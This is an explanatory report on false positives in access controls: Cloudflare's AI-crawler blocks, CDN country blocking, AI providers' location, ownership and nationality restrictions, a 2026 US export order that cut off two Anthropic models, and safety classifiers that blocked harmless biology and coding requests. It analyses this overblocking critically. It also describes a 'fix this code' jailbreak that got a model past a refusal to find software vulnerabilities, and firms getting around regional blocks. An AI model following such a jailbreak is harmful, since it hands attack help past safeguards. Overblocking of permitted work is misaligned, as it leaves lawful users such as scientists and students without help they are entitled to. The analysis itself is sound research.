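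The 2025 block applied to bots that crawled only for training. In July 2026 Cloudflare announced that from 15 September it would extend training blocks to crawlers that also served search, including Google's, unless the site owner opted out. According to Rijo's *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (2026), 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training, while under 1% block search crawlers. If no owner had opted out, at least 94% of the sites that refused training would have lost search listings they wanted to keep.

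Cloudflare changed course before the deadline. Its *Have it both ways* (2026) introduced a setting called Disallow AI Training. The setting blocks training-only crawlers, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but admits the Google, Apple and Microsoft crawlers with a request not to train on what they collect. Rijo reports that existing training blocks now turn into this request. Site owners can still choose the stricter Block setting, but it now also blocks those three companies' search crawlers.

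The new setting preserves search traffic but weakens enforcement, because once Google's crawler has the page, the owner depends on Google to honour the request. Microsoft does not plan to support the request until early 2027. According to Lee's *Say it once*, Cloudflare's August 2026 announcement, a mixed-use crawler qualifies for this treatment only if it also lets owners opt out of AI summaries and see which of their pages it made available for training. A small search company may struggle to build these tools, and Cloudflare blocks crawlers that lack them wherever an owner disallows training.

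At least one claim of accidental harm to search predates the September change. Montti (2026) relayed it in August in *Report That Cloudflare AI Bot Blocking Prevents Googlebot From Indexing Sites* but described it as anecdotal. Cloudflare has said that its training blocks did not apply to mixed-use crawlers at the time, so the cause may have been something else.

### Assistants, archives and researchers

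Cloudflare's July plan would also have blocked agents by default on pages with adverts, for all new domains. Its agent category includes the bot that fetches pages when a ChatGPT user asks about them, and AI models that operate a person's browser. Cloudflare acknowledged that "often there's a human waiting on the other end". A block on agents treats a partially sighted reader who asks an assistant to summarise a news article the same way as someone scraping the site to avoid its adverts. The August revision removed the default. New customers start with no blocks, except that sites which declare advertising income start with training disallowed. Owners can still block agents.

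Web archives fit badly into this scheme. Cloudflare lists eleven kinds of bot behaviour, from search to uptime monitoring, but not archiving or academic research. A university's crawler might count as "data collection", a category that also includes price scrapers. Cloudflare also denies verified status to bots that reproduce content in full, as archives do. Read literally, these rules would leave archives among the unverified bots that it blocks by default. Cloudflare may well make exceptions, and the rules do not show how often it blocks archives.

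Cloudflare's July and August announcements give no false positive rate for the filter. Calculating one would require a sample of refused requests whose true senders were known, and a decision about what counts as a mistake. That depends on the site owner, since one who wants to keep out AI companies may be happy to admit a library's crawler, while another wants no bots at all.

An older study gives some idea of how filtering affects researchers. For *403 Forbidden* (2018), McDonald, Bernhard and colleagues sent automated requests from rented servers in 16 countries to 6,282 websites that used Cloudflare or Akamai, another large CDN. They received what looked like country blocks for 1,068 combinations of site and country. When they retried these by hand in an ordinary browser, the site loaded in 286 cases (27%). All 286 involved Akamai, which shows the same refusal page for country blocks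 and suspected bots.

The 27% is a share of refusals, equal to about 0.3% of all 100,512 combinations that the team tried. Neither figure measures how often human visitors are wrongly refused, because the team's requests were automated. The team found that it could reduce such refusals by making its requests look more like a browser's, which scrapers can also do.

### Country blocking by CDN customers in 2018

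The team mainly wanted to measure how often websites block entire countries, which many CDNs let their customers do with a simple setting. It requested popular sites from 177 countries through a commercial service that routes traffic through the home computers of people who use Hola, a free virtual private network (VPN). To protect those people, the team removed sensitive sites from its list of the 10,000 most popular, which left 8,003. It tried each site three times per country. If a page announced a country block, the team tried 20 more times and counted the site as blocked only if at least 80% of all attempts returned such a page.

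By this test, 100 sites blocked at least one country. The median country lost only 3 sites, but four countries then under US sanctions lost far more: Syria lost 71, Iran 67, and Sudan and Cuba 66 each. In a second sample, drawn from the million most popular sites, 4.4% of those using Cloudflare, Amazon CloudFront or Google App Engine blocked at least one country.

Much of this blocking was the hosting company's decision. Google blocked sanctioned countries from everything on App Engine, its service for hosting web applications, and 40.7% of the popular sites hosted there were unavailable in at least one country. Cloudflare let its customers decide whether to block countries, and the figure for their sites was 3.1%.

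Cloudflare gave the researchers its own records, which showed how differently large and small customers behaved. It normally reserved country blocking for its Enterprise customers, but a software fault opened the feature to everyone from April to August 2018. The records give the share of domains with a block in July of that year:

| Blocked country | Enterprise customers | Free customers |
|---|---|---|
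| North Korea | 16.50% | 0.10% |
| Iran | 15.57% | 0.09% |
| Syria | 13.74% | 0.02% |
| Russia | 4.90% | 0.19% |
| China | 3.11% | 0.20% |
| Any country | 37.07% | 1.72% |

Enterprise customers mostly blocked sanctioned countries, including North Korea, which probably sends too little traffic to have caused them much trouble. Free customers were more likely to block Russia and China, perhaps to keep out spam and hacking attempts. McDonald and colleagues concluded that site owners use country-blocking tools liberally once they have them, and recommended limiting access to the tools.

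Two of the paper's authors had worked at Cloudflare, but the team's outside measurements broadly agreed with the company's records. The study counts sites, so it does not show how many people were turned away or how many of the blocks were legally required. It also misses sites that let visitors in but refuse to sell to them. Some of those turned away were not in the blocked country, because locating people by IP address is "notoriously unreliable", as McDonald writes in The Conversation.

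## What happens when an AI provider must block by country, ownership or nationality?

AI providers that block a country rely on the same kind of location data as CDNs and make similar mistakes. Blocking companies by ownership, or people by nationality, is harder because an ordinary request reveals neither. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from two of its models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone.

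### What a provider knows about its users

When a program sends a request to an AI model's API, the provider receives the text, the IP address it came from and a key, a long password that links the request to an account. The account usually includes a name, an email address and a payment card. The card gives a second clue to location, after the IP address. When a card fails, Anthropic tells the customer to check the billing address against its list of supported locations. In *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, OpenAI warns that it blocks customers who use payment methods from countries outside its list.

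These clues show roughly where a machine is and where a payment card was issued, but not who the user is or who owns the user's company. A Canadian engineer in Seattle and the American at the next desk may use the same company account from the same IP address. A firm registered in Singapore, with a Singaporean card, looks the same to the provider whether its parent company is in Singapore or Shenzhen.

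| The rule depends on | What the provider usually has | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Location | IP address, billing address | Evidence of where each user physically is |
| Ownership | Company name, billing address | Shareholder records for every company up the chain |
| Nationality | Nothing reliable | Proof of citizenship or permanent residence for each user |

### Country lists and their errors

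OpenAI publishes a list of the countries and territories where it supports its API. The list omits mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and includes Ukraine "with certain exceptions". Anthropic offers its Claude chatbot only to customers "physically located" in regions it supports.

OpenAI began enforcing its list more strictly in 2024. That June it warned developers that it would start blocking API traffic from unsupported regions in July, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Taking Steps to Block China's Access to Its AI Tools* (2024). Alibaba and Zhipu AI, two Chinese competitors, posted notices inviting developers to switch to their own products.

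The warnings also reached developers who did not know what had triggered them. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes one who used several keys for different projects and could not tell which had caused the problem. In *Identifying API Keys with Traffic from Unsupported Regions*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the developer says support staff eventually traced it to an app running on Cloudflare's servers. About 5% of the app's traffic had probably come from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau. Disabling the app's key would therefore have stopped about 19 requests from other places for every one OpenAI meant to block. The developer advised others to turn away users from unsupported regions themselves, which is more precise because an app's developer can see each user's address and refuse only those users.

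Other people who seemed to be in supported countries also received the warning. unwire.hk (2024), a Hong Kong technology site, collected complaints from social media. One user had connected only from a server in the United States and from Dnipro, Ukraine. Another pointed out that Spain and Switzerland were on OpenAI's list of supported countries. Some of these warnings may have been correct, since a thief using a stolen key in China would trigger the same email. The recipients had no way to check.

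A clearer error occurred in June 2025, when OpenAI's API began refusing requests from servers in Google's Seoul data centre as coming from an unsupported country, although OpenAI supports South Korea. Ashuro, a developer, reported the fault on Google Cloud's forum. Ashuro suspected that OpenAI was misreading the servers' location from their IP addresses, and planned to move the service to another region. Another developer, uiui123131 (2025), reported on OpenAI's forum that servers in Seoul were getting the same error. The mistake could cut off an app's users in any country, because OpenAI was checking the location of the server.

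OpenAI warns that travellers who opened their accounts in a supported country may have trouble logging in from an unsupported one, and that the error can continue after they return home. It suggests clearing the browser's stored data or trying another browser. The rule on payment methods can also affect people who have moved abroad, such as a Chinese student in Berlin who still pays with a card from home.

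VPNs, which make a user's traffic appear to come from somewhere else, cause errors in both directions. A Londoner whose VPN happens to route traffic through Hong Kong appears to be in an unsupported location, while someone in Shanghai who connects through Tokyo appears to be in a supported one. People trying to evade the block will choose the exit country carefully, but people who use a VPN for privacy may not think about it.

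All these reports come from people who noticed a fault and posted about it, so they cannot supply a false positive rate.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

Location checks don't stop a Chinese company from using an AI model through an office abroad. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic barred organisations controlled from unsupported jurisdictions, wherever they operate, including any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel these companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use Claude's answers to train competing models. TRT World reported in *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) that the change could affect hundreds of millions in revenue, and called it the first public ban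 of its kind by a major US AI company.

The rule affects many people who have little to do with its purpose. If a Chinese group buys 51% of a Swedish manufacturer, the manufacturer's Swedish engineers lose access, even if they work on washing machines and the parent company never sees their data. If the group buys 49%, the engineers might keep access, unless Anthropic decides that the group controls the company in some other way.

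Indirect ownership is harder to judge. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a Singaporean firm, which owns 60% of a German one. The Chinese company's economic share of the German firm is only 36% (0.6 × 0.6), but it has a majority at each step and can probably control both firms. Anthropic's announcement does not specify whether economic share or majority control at each step counts, although its emphasis on control suggests the latter. Either way, a provider can't identify the German firm's owners from its payment card or IP address.

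The ban has not kept Chinese companies out entirely. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, relays reports that companies such as Ant Group and ByteDance had used overseas entities and cloud services to reach Claude, and that Anthropic had stepped up detection. Personal accounts have no corporate owner for Anthropic to investigate. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI丨Anthropic據報加大力道封堵 防中企繞道用Claude* (2026), five ByteDance employees told the *Financial Times* that the company did not obtain access for its staff but had started reimbursing engineers for personal subscriptions.

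American ownership does not guarantee access either. Goldman Sachs removed Claude from its internal AI platform for bankers in Hong Kong after consulting Anthropic and deciding to read their contract strictly, according to Reuters' *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from using Anthropic AI source says*. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini remained available on the platform, although OpenAI does not list Hong Kong as supported. JPMorgan also withdrew Claude from its Hong Kong staff over licensing terms, according to Stanciuc (2026), *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff*. Colleagues in the same job at the same bank can therefore have different tools depending on their office.

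Nationality is different from location and ownership, so a Chinese citizen who lives in France and works for a French company falls outside both restrictions. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*, published in November 2026, relays accounts from users who lost access after verifying their identity with a Chinese passport, while others kept it. These accounts do not establish that Anthropic refuses people because of the passport. Access from an unsupported region can trigger an identity check, so some of those users may have been in China. If a Chinese passport does count against people who live elsewhere, it is a poor proxy for location and will mostly harm the diaspora.

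### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, under its Project Glasswing programme.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees.

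The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Within hours it had disabled both models for all customers, although the order did not require it to cut off Americans. Every American user lost access, so the false positive rate was 100% measured against the order's stated target.

It is unclear how many people lost access to Fable 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the model was "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that may refer to everyone who could have used it. Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days, so few businesses can have depended on it heavily. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available, so most customers lost only what Fable 5 did better than the next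 best model.

Legion, a US company that builds software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June over losing access to Fable 5, which it was integrating into its products. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that some of Legion's developers are Canadians working from Canada. They would have lost access even if Anthropic had done only what the order required, but the shutdown also cut off Legion's American staff, whom the government had not targeted. Legion did not blame Anthropic. In its complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, it argued that Anthropic had merely obeyed the government under threat of enforcement.

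On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the order. He allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). More than 100 US institutions qualified. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place until 30 June, when the government lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 began returning to users worldwide on 1 July, with a new safety classifier aimed at the reported weakness. Access to Mythos 5 remained limited to selected partners, as it had been before the order.

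### How using a model in America can count as an export

US export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. If an American company shows controlled technical plans to a foreign engineer in its California office, the law treats the disclosure as an export to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, because the engineer could take the knowledge home. This is called a deemed export. The rule exempts US citizens and lawful permanent residents, so a French citizen with a green card may see the plans while a French colleague on a work visa may not.

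Whether this rule covers a chatbot is disputed. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and that a Fable 5 user sees neither the model's code nor its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The US export agency has long taken a similar view of other software. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the agency published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software through the cloud was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the agency clearly had that power already.

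The government could reply in two ways. First, access may give away some of the technology after all, because a competitor can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Second, some answers may themselves count as controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export law defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which could cover instructions for a cyberattack. But that argument justifies restricting particular answers better than banning all use of the model.

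The order was also much broader than its legal basis. Lutnick cited a rule that lets the government require licences when exports might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department usually sends such letters to chip companies about particular customers. This time the restriction covered every foreign national, including people with no link to military intelligence. The government had already used nationality as a proxy for danger before Anthropic extended the block to Americans.

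### How serious was the security problem?

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and provides it with cloud services. They had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, to review the report, and *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) describes what she found. When the researchers gave Fable 5 vulnerable software and asked it to review the code for security issues, it refused. When they asked it to "fix this code", it wrote the repairs, which required finding the faults first. The researchers then turned its output by hand into scripts for testing the repairs. An attacker could use the same trick to look for weaknesses in someone else's software.

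According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, defended the government by arguing that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon usable, and that the administration had acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials had a separate worry about Mythos 5 because they thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company.

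Anthropic replied that the jailbreak revealed nothing special about Fable 5. In its tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case, the Amazon researchers also got Fable 5 to write code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

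Many security professionals agreed, and 54 of them signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. About 100 had signed by 15 June. They accepted that Anthropic's models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but argued that others could do similar work, so the order took a useful tool from defenders without denying much to attackers. Moussouris, who also signed, thought that any attempt to block the technique would make the model worse at defence. William Wright, the head of Closed Door Security, did not sign. He said the government's reaction suggested that the jailbreak worries were real, but that cutting off access so abruptly would create chaos (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*).

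Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, and many of the signatories work for companies that use such tools. But their central claim is easy to test by giving the same code to other models, and Lutnick offered no evidence against it in his letter. Four members of Congress asked the Commerce Department whether the capability was unique to Anthropic's models and whether the department had evaluated other models by the same standard (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

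The government's better argument is that a jailbreak might unlock other abilities. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model, so only the safeguards keep the public from using those abilities. Nobody had found a jailbreak that unlocked them broadly, but Anthropic expected that someone eventually would. An official who could not tell whether the Amazon technique was a first step towards one might reasonably want to stop access first and examine the evidence afterwards. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) describes this as the conservative course. The risk is a reason to act quickly, but it does not explain why access should depend on nationality, since an American criminal could type the same three words.

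### Would nationality checks have helped?

With more time, Anthropic could have asked users for proof of citizenship or permanent residence. This might have been affordable. Assuming 10 million Americans wanted Fable 5 back and each check cost $2, the total would have been $20 million, and investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. But an American driving licence would not have been enough, because foreign nationals can hold one. Citizens without a passport would have had to find a birth certificate or go without Fable 5.

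Business customers would have been much harder to check. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that the restriction could apply to foreign employees and contractors who use the model indirectly, through internal tools or automated agents. Anthropic sees only the company's account, so each employer would have had to sort its staff by nationality and separate their requests. An online shop with a customer-service chatbot built on Fable 5 might have had to check its shoppers' nationality too.

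Even perfect checks would have restored the models only to Americans and permanent residents, excluding users such as hospitals in allied countries, foreign students at US universities and Legion's Canadian developers. A foreign spy with a stolen American identity, however, might have passed the checks. Rozenshtein points out that even a narrower control, covering only the model's weights, could have kept some of Anthropic's own researchers from fixing the problem that worried the government.

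The 26 June relief avoided nationality checks. Lutnick named organisations and allowed access for all their employees, including foreign ones. Anthropic could act on this because it knows which organisations it has contracts with. But the approach favoured large institutions and did not help individuals, foreign governments or companies like Legion that used Fable 5.

The case suggests only that an operator may have to block everyone when a rule depends on something it cannot see and it must comply at once. The deadline matters as much as the missing information. If the government had ordered Anthropic to block particular countries, the company could probably have done so that evening with its existing location checks, though with some errors. If an order about nationality had come with a month's notice, many Americans might have kept their access, but the people the government feared would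 also have had access for that month. The claim that no partial shutdown was possible also rests mainly on Anthropic's word. The company might, for example, have kept the models running for a few customers who could vouch for all their staff, although a mistake would have exposed it to criminal penalties.

A narrower order, limited to Chinese users, would have added little except legal force, because Anthropic already excluded users in China. The reports about Ant and ByteDance suggest that determined companies could get around the existing blocks. Shutting the models down closed those routes completely, but only by cutting off every user.

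## How many legitimate requests do AI safety classifiers block?

Safety classifiers screen requests by their content, so they don't require the sender's location or nationality. Anthropic reports that its classifiers' block rates have ranged from 1 query in 2,000 in one system to nearly 1 session in 20 for Claude Fable 5 at launch. But these are averages, and the rates differ greatly between users. In June 2026, for example, Fable 5 rejected almost every question about biology.

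### How a classifier blocks a request

A classifier is usually a smaller AI model that runs alongside the main one and scores each request, and often the answer as the main model writes it. If the score passes a threshold the provider sets, the system intervenes. Checking the answer as well as the question helps because a harmless-looking question can produce a dangerous reply.

Running a large classifier on all traffic takes a lot of computing power, so some providers screen in stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A detector called a probe, which needs very little computing power, reads the main model's internal signals while the model writes. Out of every 10,000 queries, the probe sends about 550 to a separate classifier. The system combines the two scores, and 5 of the 10,000 queries end in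 a refusal.

Some flagged requests still get an answer. In Anthropic's apps, a less capable model answers flagged Fable 5 requests, and users see a notice about the switch. Anthropic calls this fallback a far better experience than a refusal. API customers get a refusal unless they set up the fallback themselves, so a flagged request may fail in an app whose developer has not done so.

No threshold can perfectly separate good requests from bad ones, because the same request may serve either purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the germ they want to protect people from. Someone building a biological weapon might ask the same questions as these scientists, which is why such work is called dual-use.

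Anthropic blocks much dual-use work. It also blocks some requests that it considers probably harmless, a band it calls the "safety margin". With a wider margin, the classifier is more likely to catch a harmful request that looks milder than it is, and someone who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only low-risk material. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would block many more harmless requests.

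A provider and its users may disagree about what counts as a mistake. In biology, Anthropic counts a false positive when the classifier flags content outside the range it is meant to block. Dual-use research falls inside that range, so blocking a vaccine researcher's dual-use request counts as correct, even though the researcher is acting lawfully. A provider can therefore truthfully report fewer false positives while still blocking some lawful professionals.

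### Anthropic's earlier classifiers

Anthropic's current approach goes back to Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics in plain language, and had an AI model generate example requests and answers for each topic. They then trained classifiers on the examples. Their prototype withstood attacks well but refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which made it unusable in practice. Later versions refused far less:

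| System | Share refused | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | About 44% | Claude.ai traffic |
| Improved classifiers with the prototype's rules, 2025 | About 1.74% | Claude.ai traffic |
| Chemical-weapons classifiers, 2025 | 0.38 percentage points more than without them | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations |
| Older design, as rebuilt for the 2026 paper | 0.073% | Production traffic |
| Final system in the 2026 paper | 0.050% | Production traffic, December 2025 |

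Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, which suggests that refusals fell by almost 90%. But their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the new techniques probably account for little of the fall. Different thresholds, training data or counting methods may explain the rest. The 0.38-point figure was measured on conversations, each of which can contain many queries, and amounts to only about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000.

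These figures include any real attempts at misuse, so they are not false positive rates. Such attempts are probably rare in ordinary traffic, but even when a system refuses only 1 query in 2,000, a fair number of the refused queries could be real attempts. The only way to tell is to check the refused queries by hand.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the chemical-weapons classifiers on harmless exam questions. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, which tests graduate-level science. Sharma and colleagues think the classifiers lacked the chemistry knowledge to distinguish difficult questions from dangerous ones. They found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes.

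The 2026 system might not share that advantage. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, its low-compute probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. They do not give a rate for scientists using the finished system, and it may be much higher than the overall 0.05%.

### Fable 5 at launch

The classifiers on Fable 5 screened for a much wider range of requests. They covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. At the launch on 9 June 2026, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

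It also said that Fable 5 would pass most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer sure this was enough. In one test, the model behind Fable 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy better than specialised software did. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. In August, Anthropic said it had launched Fable 5 with "almost all biology queries blocked".

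The classifiers could interrupt nearly every biology session and still average below 5% overall, because most people use Fable 5 for other things. If 4% of sessions involve biology and the classifiers interrupt all of them, along with 0.5% of other sessions, the overall rate is about 4.5%. If half of the biologists then switch to a competitor, the rate falls to about 2.5% without any change to the classifiers.

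The 5% rate for sessions is not directly comparable to the 0.05% rate for queries in the earlier system, because a session may contain dozens of requests and counts as flagged if any one of them is. Long sessions, such as those in which the model works through a programming project, are therefore more likely to be flagged than single questions.

Some users triggered the classifiers before asking anything about science. *It blocked us at 'hello'*, a June news article, quotes Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. He reported that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of "essentially every session", even after inputs like "Hello".

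The surrounding material may have been responsible. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A disease modeller's project files could therefore trigger a block even when the message itself is harmless. After a switch, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user changes it back. Even then, the original request may set off the classifier again because it is still part of the conversation. One false alarm can affect much more work than a count of flagged requests suggests.

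### What outside testers found

Companies that test AI models ran into the same problem because their tests contain many difficult science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, collects their results from shortly before and after the launch. Artificial Analysis, which combines ten tests into one index, found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks. The model fell back on about 35% of tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a set of long practical tasks. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

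A model's average score can obscure how often it refuses questions on a particular benchmark. Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, first letting Opus 4.8 answer the questions Fable 5 refused and then counting every refusal as a failure. On Vals AI's overall index, the score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, it fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of the GPQA Diamond questions, because a refusal lowered the score only if Opus 4.8 had answered correctly.

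On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 completed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone. When a fallback passed some or all of the work to Opus 4.8, the success rate was 17.6%, about a quarter lower. Some of this difference may be because the classifiers mostly diverted scientific tasks, which may have been harder.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports a smaller test on ordinary coursework. Fable 5 received the first 15 questions from each of eight MMLU subjects, one at a time, with instructions to give only the letter of the correct answer. It refused 43 of the 120 questions (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered all of them under the same conditions.

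| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions described an environmental change that favoured taller giraffes, a standard example for teaching natural selection. Another asked how long the body takes to restore an energy-storing chemical after hard exercise.

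The 36% figure depends heavily on the choice of subjects. It is 71% for biology, chemistry and medicine alone, and 0% for mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. The samples are also too small to support the claim that Fable 5 blocked school biology more often than virology, since a gap of four questions could easily be due to chance. Even if Fable 5 blocked 15 out of 15 questions, its true block rate could be around 80%.

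The test's author is unknown, so its results deserve less weight than those of established testers. Still, the control run with Opus 4.8 makes it unlikely that faulty prompts caused the refusals, and the biology results match Anthropic's description. The computer security result seems inconsistent with the near-total refusals that Vals AI found, probably because MMLU tests textbook facts, while Fable 5's cyber classifier mainly detects practical work such as finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic retrained the biology classifier in August, so repeating the test now would measure a different system.

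### The June and August updates

Anthropic first made the safeguards stricter. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after the June export-control directive, with a new classifier aimed at the "fix this code" technique that Amazon's researchers had reported. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It did not say how much more often. The 99% figure covers only attempts to use that technique, so it does not show how many ordinary programmers the classifier interrupts.

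The security gain from blocking that technique seems small. According to Anthropic, the technique had only given access to routine defensive work within or near the safety margin. When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and it had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. An attacker may therefore get much the same help from Opus 4.8, unless its own safeguards block the request. A programmer whose request about a harmless bug is blocked gets a weaker model for the rest of the conversation.

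A stronger argument for the new classifier is that it might stop related techniques that nobody has found yet. Anthropic says the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. This is evidence that the safeguards can stop attacks, but it doesn't show whether they could do so with fewer false alarms.

The August update relaxed the biology safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. The added detail was likely to help, because Sharma and colleagues had found that classifiers work much better when trained on harmless topics as well as forbidden ones. Anthropic reported that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its testing.

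People asking about symptoms, laboratory results or biology homework probably gained the most. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. If such requests had made up 15% of the earlier fallbacks, the whole reduction could have come from patients, doctors and students, with no improvement for virologists.

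Anthropic defends the broad block at launch by saying that the alternative was to delay Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months. If so, biologists lost little, since they could still use Opus and would not have had Fable 5 during the delay anyway. The defence weakens if the temporary block lasts for months, because biologists are then left with weaker tools than their colleagues in other fields. It also holds only if Anthropic could not have built a narrower classifier before launch, which outsiders cannot check.

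By the autumn, Anthropic had extended the safeguards to Fable 5.1 and was charging for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers stopped before the model had written anything. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, but a biologist can also be charged for a lawful request that is blocked. Anthropic does not charge for requests that its other classifiers stop at that stage. It says it chose the three categories where its false positive rates were lowest as of September 2026. This suggests that false alarms were more common in cybersecurity, but the company gave no rates.

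### OpenAI's rerouting of programmers

OpenAI faced similar complaints in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it considered its most capable yet for cybersecurity. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI warned that its monitoring might affect developers and security professionals while it adjusted the classifiers. It pointed out that someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in their code may want to fix the software or attack it.

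The monitoring works in two stages. A fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity, and a slower model then assesses how risky it is. OpenAI tested the second stage on examples labelled by security experts, including borderline cases and attacks that an earlier version had missed. The monitor caught 77.8% of the risky prompts and 88.8% of the risky responses. Its precision was 37.1% for prompts and 24.1% for responses, so about three-quarters of the responses it flagged were not risky enough to block.

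These figures do not give the false positive rate, which also depends on how many of the examples were risky. If 100 out of 1,000 responses were risky, the monitor would catch 89 of them and wrongly flag about 280 of the other 900, a false positive rate of 31%. The rate in ordinary use is probably much lower, because OpenAI chose difficult examples for the test. But risky requests are rarer in ordinary use, which lowers precision, so precision there could be higher or lower than in the test.

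OpenAI accepted low precision to miss fewer attacks, and acknowledged that it would sometimes block low-risk work. False alarms can also harm security, because each one adds to the cases that people or software must review. OpenAI lists the resulting delay in finding real attackers among its remaining risks.

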